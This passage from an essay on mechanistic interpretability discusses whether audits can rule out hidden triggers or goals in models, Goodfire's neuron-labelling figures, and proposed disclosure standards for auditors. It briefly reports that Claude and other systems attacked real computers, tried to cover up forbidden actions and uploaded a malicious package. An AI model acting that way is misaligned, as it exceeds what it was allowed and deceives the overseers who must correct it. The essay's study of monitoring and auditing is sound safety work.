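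Researchers might find a separate mechanistic explanation for each small region of possible inputs but no explanation that holds for all of them. An auditor could still clear a model if the regions together covered every input it might receive. But someone would have to show that they did, and a hidden trigger is most likely to lie in a region nobody has thought to examine.

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott, in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), doubt that people could use a full explanation, because a very large model may be too complex to explain in terms short enough for a person to grasp. Dividing the work lets engineers certify an airliner even though nobody understands every part of it, but a neural network is harder to divide. Engineers designed the airliner's parts to have separate jobs and limited effects on one another, while researchers have to discover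 where the divisions in a network are, and there may not be clean ones.

Anthropic, whose researchers proposed enumerating features, has also changed course. Lindsey wrote in December 2026 that the interpretability team had historically focused mainly on a long-term attempt to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components. Over the previous year, the team had moved towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards describing models at different levels of abstraction. It now concentrates on catching misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't put into words and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour.

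Lindsey argues largely from events. Claude and other systems have attacked real computers and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigating why often depends on finding out what the model was "thinking" when it acted, or which details of the situation influenced it. The need for monitoring is also growing. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's.

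Investigating an incident and monitoring a model don't require a complete explanation of the model. To find out why a model uploaded a malicious package, investigators need to cover only the mechanisms active in that run. A monitor needs at least one dependable sign of trouble. But a lab could become very good at both tasks and still be unable to say that a new model is free of a particular goal. Lindsey doesn't claim that full understanding is impossible, and the team continues to do basic research on how models think and generalise.

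The two sides are closer than their titles suggest. Gao thanks Nanda and Lindsey for comments on drafts of his essay, and he values open-ended exploration for the breakthroughs it produces. Much of the disagreement is about how much time researchers have and whether AI agents will soon do most of the work.

### Goodfire's neuron audit

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability startup, argued in "Neural Networks Are Already Clean" that full understanding may be much closer than either side thought. He claimed that most neurons have one main meaning and that researchers, including himself, had misread the evidence for superposition.

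Cammarata's best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image model. The neuron responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and for years researchers cited it as proof that networks pack unrelated concepts together. He now thinks it detects V shapes. *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that the neuron also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes push its activation in the opposite direction.

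Cammarata calls the process by which a neuron learns one pattern and then learns related ones *recursive generalisation*. For instance, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain the letters "iy". Another neuron responded mostly to "pr" but also to apparently random strings in web addresses. When Cammarata decoded the strings, he found "pr" words in them.

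He reports two main sets of figures for language models:

| Model | Sample or unit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 500 random neurons out of 307,200 | About 70% have one main meaning |
| Qwen3-32B | Neuron poles | About 90% have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained |

When Cammarata worked at OpenAI in 2023, he could interpret only 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's neurons. That figure can't be compared directly with the 90%, which comes from a different model and counts poles. A pole is one direction of a neuron's activity, positive or negative, and the two are counted separately because they can have different functions. Even within GPT-2 XL, the rise from 1.7% to 70% reflects both better tools and a different idea of what counts as an interpretation.

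A random sample of 500 estimates the GPT-2 XL figure to within about four percentage points, so sampling error is a minor problem. The judgement behind each label is much less certain. According to IBTimes UK, Nanda thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and several of its examples still look to him like mixtures of meanings. IBTimes UK also reports that he doesn't think the work significantly changes the overall picture.

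A loose definition could inflate the figures. The newsletter Hyperdimensional, which is sympathetic to Cammarata, describes a hypothetical neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles and insulin. The list looks random until someone suggests that all these things are made in Italy. But a clever enough reader, or a language model, can invent a connection between the items in many random lists. Researchers should test the neuron's label by using it to predict the neuron's response to new inputs. If the label is right, Italian cheese should activate the neuron and a German sports car shouldn't. Under Gao's stricter test, researchers would replace the neurons' real activations with predictions from their labels and check whether the model still works.

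Cammarata calls the Qwen audit preliminary, and a technical companion paper had not yet been published when the essay appeared. Goodfire produced the figures itself and has a commercial interest in them. Arora and colleagues give some independent support for working with neurons, because they found circuits of neurons about as small as circuits of SAE features. But the neurons in a small circuit can each have several meanings, so this doesn't confirm the 90% figure.

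If the figures are correct, they would help with the first premise in a way that dictionaries can't. "97% understood" would be a percentage of a known total, since neurons can be counted even though nobody knows how many features a model has. Cammarata's 90% and 7% add up to the 97% used in the earlier calculation. Counting only the 90% of poles with one main job lowers the chance of understanding all 20 parts to 12%. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons, and so about 3.3 million poles, of which the unexplained 2–4% would be roughly 65,000 to 130,000. The count also excludes attention heads, which a mechanism for X could use.

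Cammarata also argues that understanding the whole network may be easier than understanding only the parts people care about. He compares interpretability to a jigsaw puzzle or crossword, where each solved part limits what its neighbours can be. He doubts that researchers can extract a concept as vague as deception directly from a mass of unexplained neurons. Deception probably consists of many smaller pieces, and the distinctions between them may matter for safety. He would rather map everything first and then measure whatever interests the auditor.

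This is a serious challenge to selective methods, which have to decide what is relevant before anyone knows what the surrounding parts do. The crossword comparison also suggests a risk, because a wrong answer can fit the letters around it and lead the solver to more wrong answers. A set of labels could likewise be consistent but wrong, particularly if one language model wrote them all, so researchers would still need interventions to check them.

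A correct label for every neuron doesn't explain what combinations of neurons do, as in Nanda's example of pointed objects and socks. GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion possible pairs of neurons. Researchers could use the weights to find the neurons that strongly affect each other and ignore most pairs, but small effects can add up. The mechanisms that worry auditors may also involve far more than two neurons.

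Cammarata says he found similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters. The strongest version of his claim, which he presents for now as highly speculative, is that a network's own neurons and connections may be most of what researchers need.

### What auditors should disclose

Readers of an audit need to know how much the explanation covered, and some proposals would now require auditors to report this. *What AI Governance Needs from Mechanistic Auditing* (2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, sets out eight requirements for audits that regulators could use. Under its proposal, experts in the relevant field, such as medicine or law, define the safety properties. Technical auditors find and validate the relevant circuits, then translate the explanations into the experts' terms and estimate their coverage. If the developer corrects a problem, someone checks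 that the correction lasts and has no harmful side effects.

The paper finds that current methods fail on two of the eight. They can't automatically find circuits at the necessary scale, and they can't faithfully translate explanations into an expert's concepts with a measured level of coverage. Translation involves both coverage and salience. A doctor who is told "the model relies on the patient's age" also needs to know how much of the model's decision that sentence accounts for.

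The auditor also has to say what the estimate is a percentage of, because the same audit could label 97% of the neurons, trace 61% of the influence on one output back to the prompt, and examine none of the conversations longer than fifty messages. A developer who could choose which figure to publish would probably choose the 97%.

Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, want the field to develop shared guidelines for checking such claims. They describe two peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism. A third paper later found that both explanations were partly right but could not be compared because their methods differed. A reader of only one of the first two papers could not have known this.

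They don't propose a finished standard, but they give examples of what guidelines could require:

- Test an explanation on new inputs and on inputs changed to challenge it.
- Use random or complete sets of examples, and report the cases where the explanation fails.
- Run the same method on a random model to check that the result gets worse.
- Back up correlations with ablations or other interventions.
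- For a dictionary feature, check its *recall*, which is the share of relevant cases where it is active.

Recall would be especially useful to the auditor worried about dependence. If 200 test messages come from lonely users and the "lonely user" feature is active on 150 of them, its recall is 75%. The auditor should then check whether more specific features have absorbed the other 50 cases. A high labelling score would not rule out these misses, because the label could be correct every time the feature is active.

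Standards need care because a test for minimality can reject a complete circuit. Lan and colleagues require that removing any single part make the circuit match the network less well. The two-head circuit {A, B}, where either head can do the task alone, fails this test, although it is complete and meets the definition of minimality used for the indirect-object circuit. To pass, it would have to leave out the backup head.

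Lan and colleagues warn that a checklist can give a false sense of rigour, and they want their guidelines to remain open to revision. They propose a public platform where researchers can post failed replications, criticisms and partial results, many of which now get lost in chat servers and social media. They also want a record of which assumptions, experiments and earlier claims each conclusion depends on. If researchers found that a feature's label was wrong, auditors could look up every audit that had relied on that label.

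Biologists have a minimum reporting standard for microarray experiments, which measure the activity of many genes at once. An equivalent for model audits could require a statement such as "In 5,000 conversations, we found no mechanism for discouraging users from leaving. Our method finds 58% of planted flaws, and 3% of neurons remain unexplained, mostly in the last ten layers." Another auditor could then run more conversations, plant different flaws or start with those ten layers.
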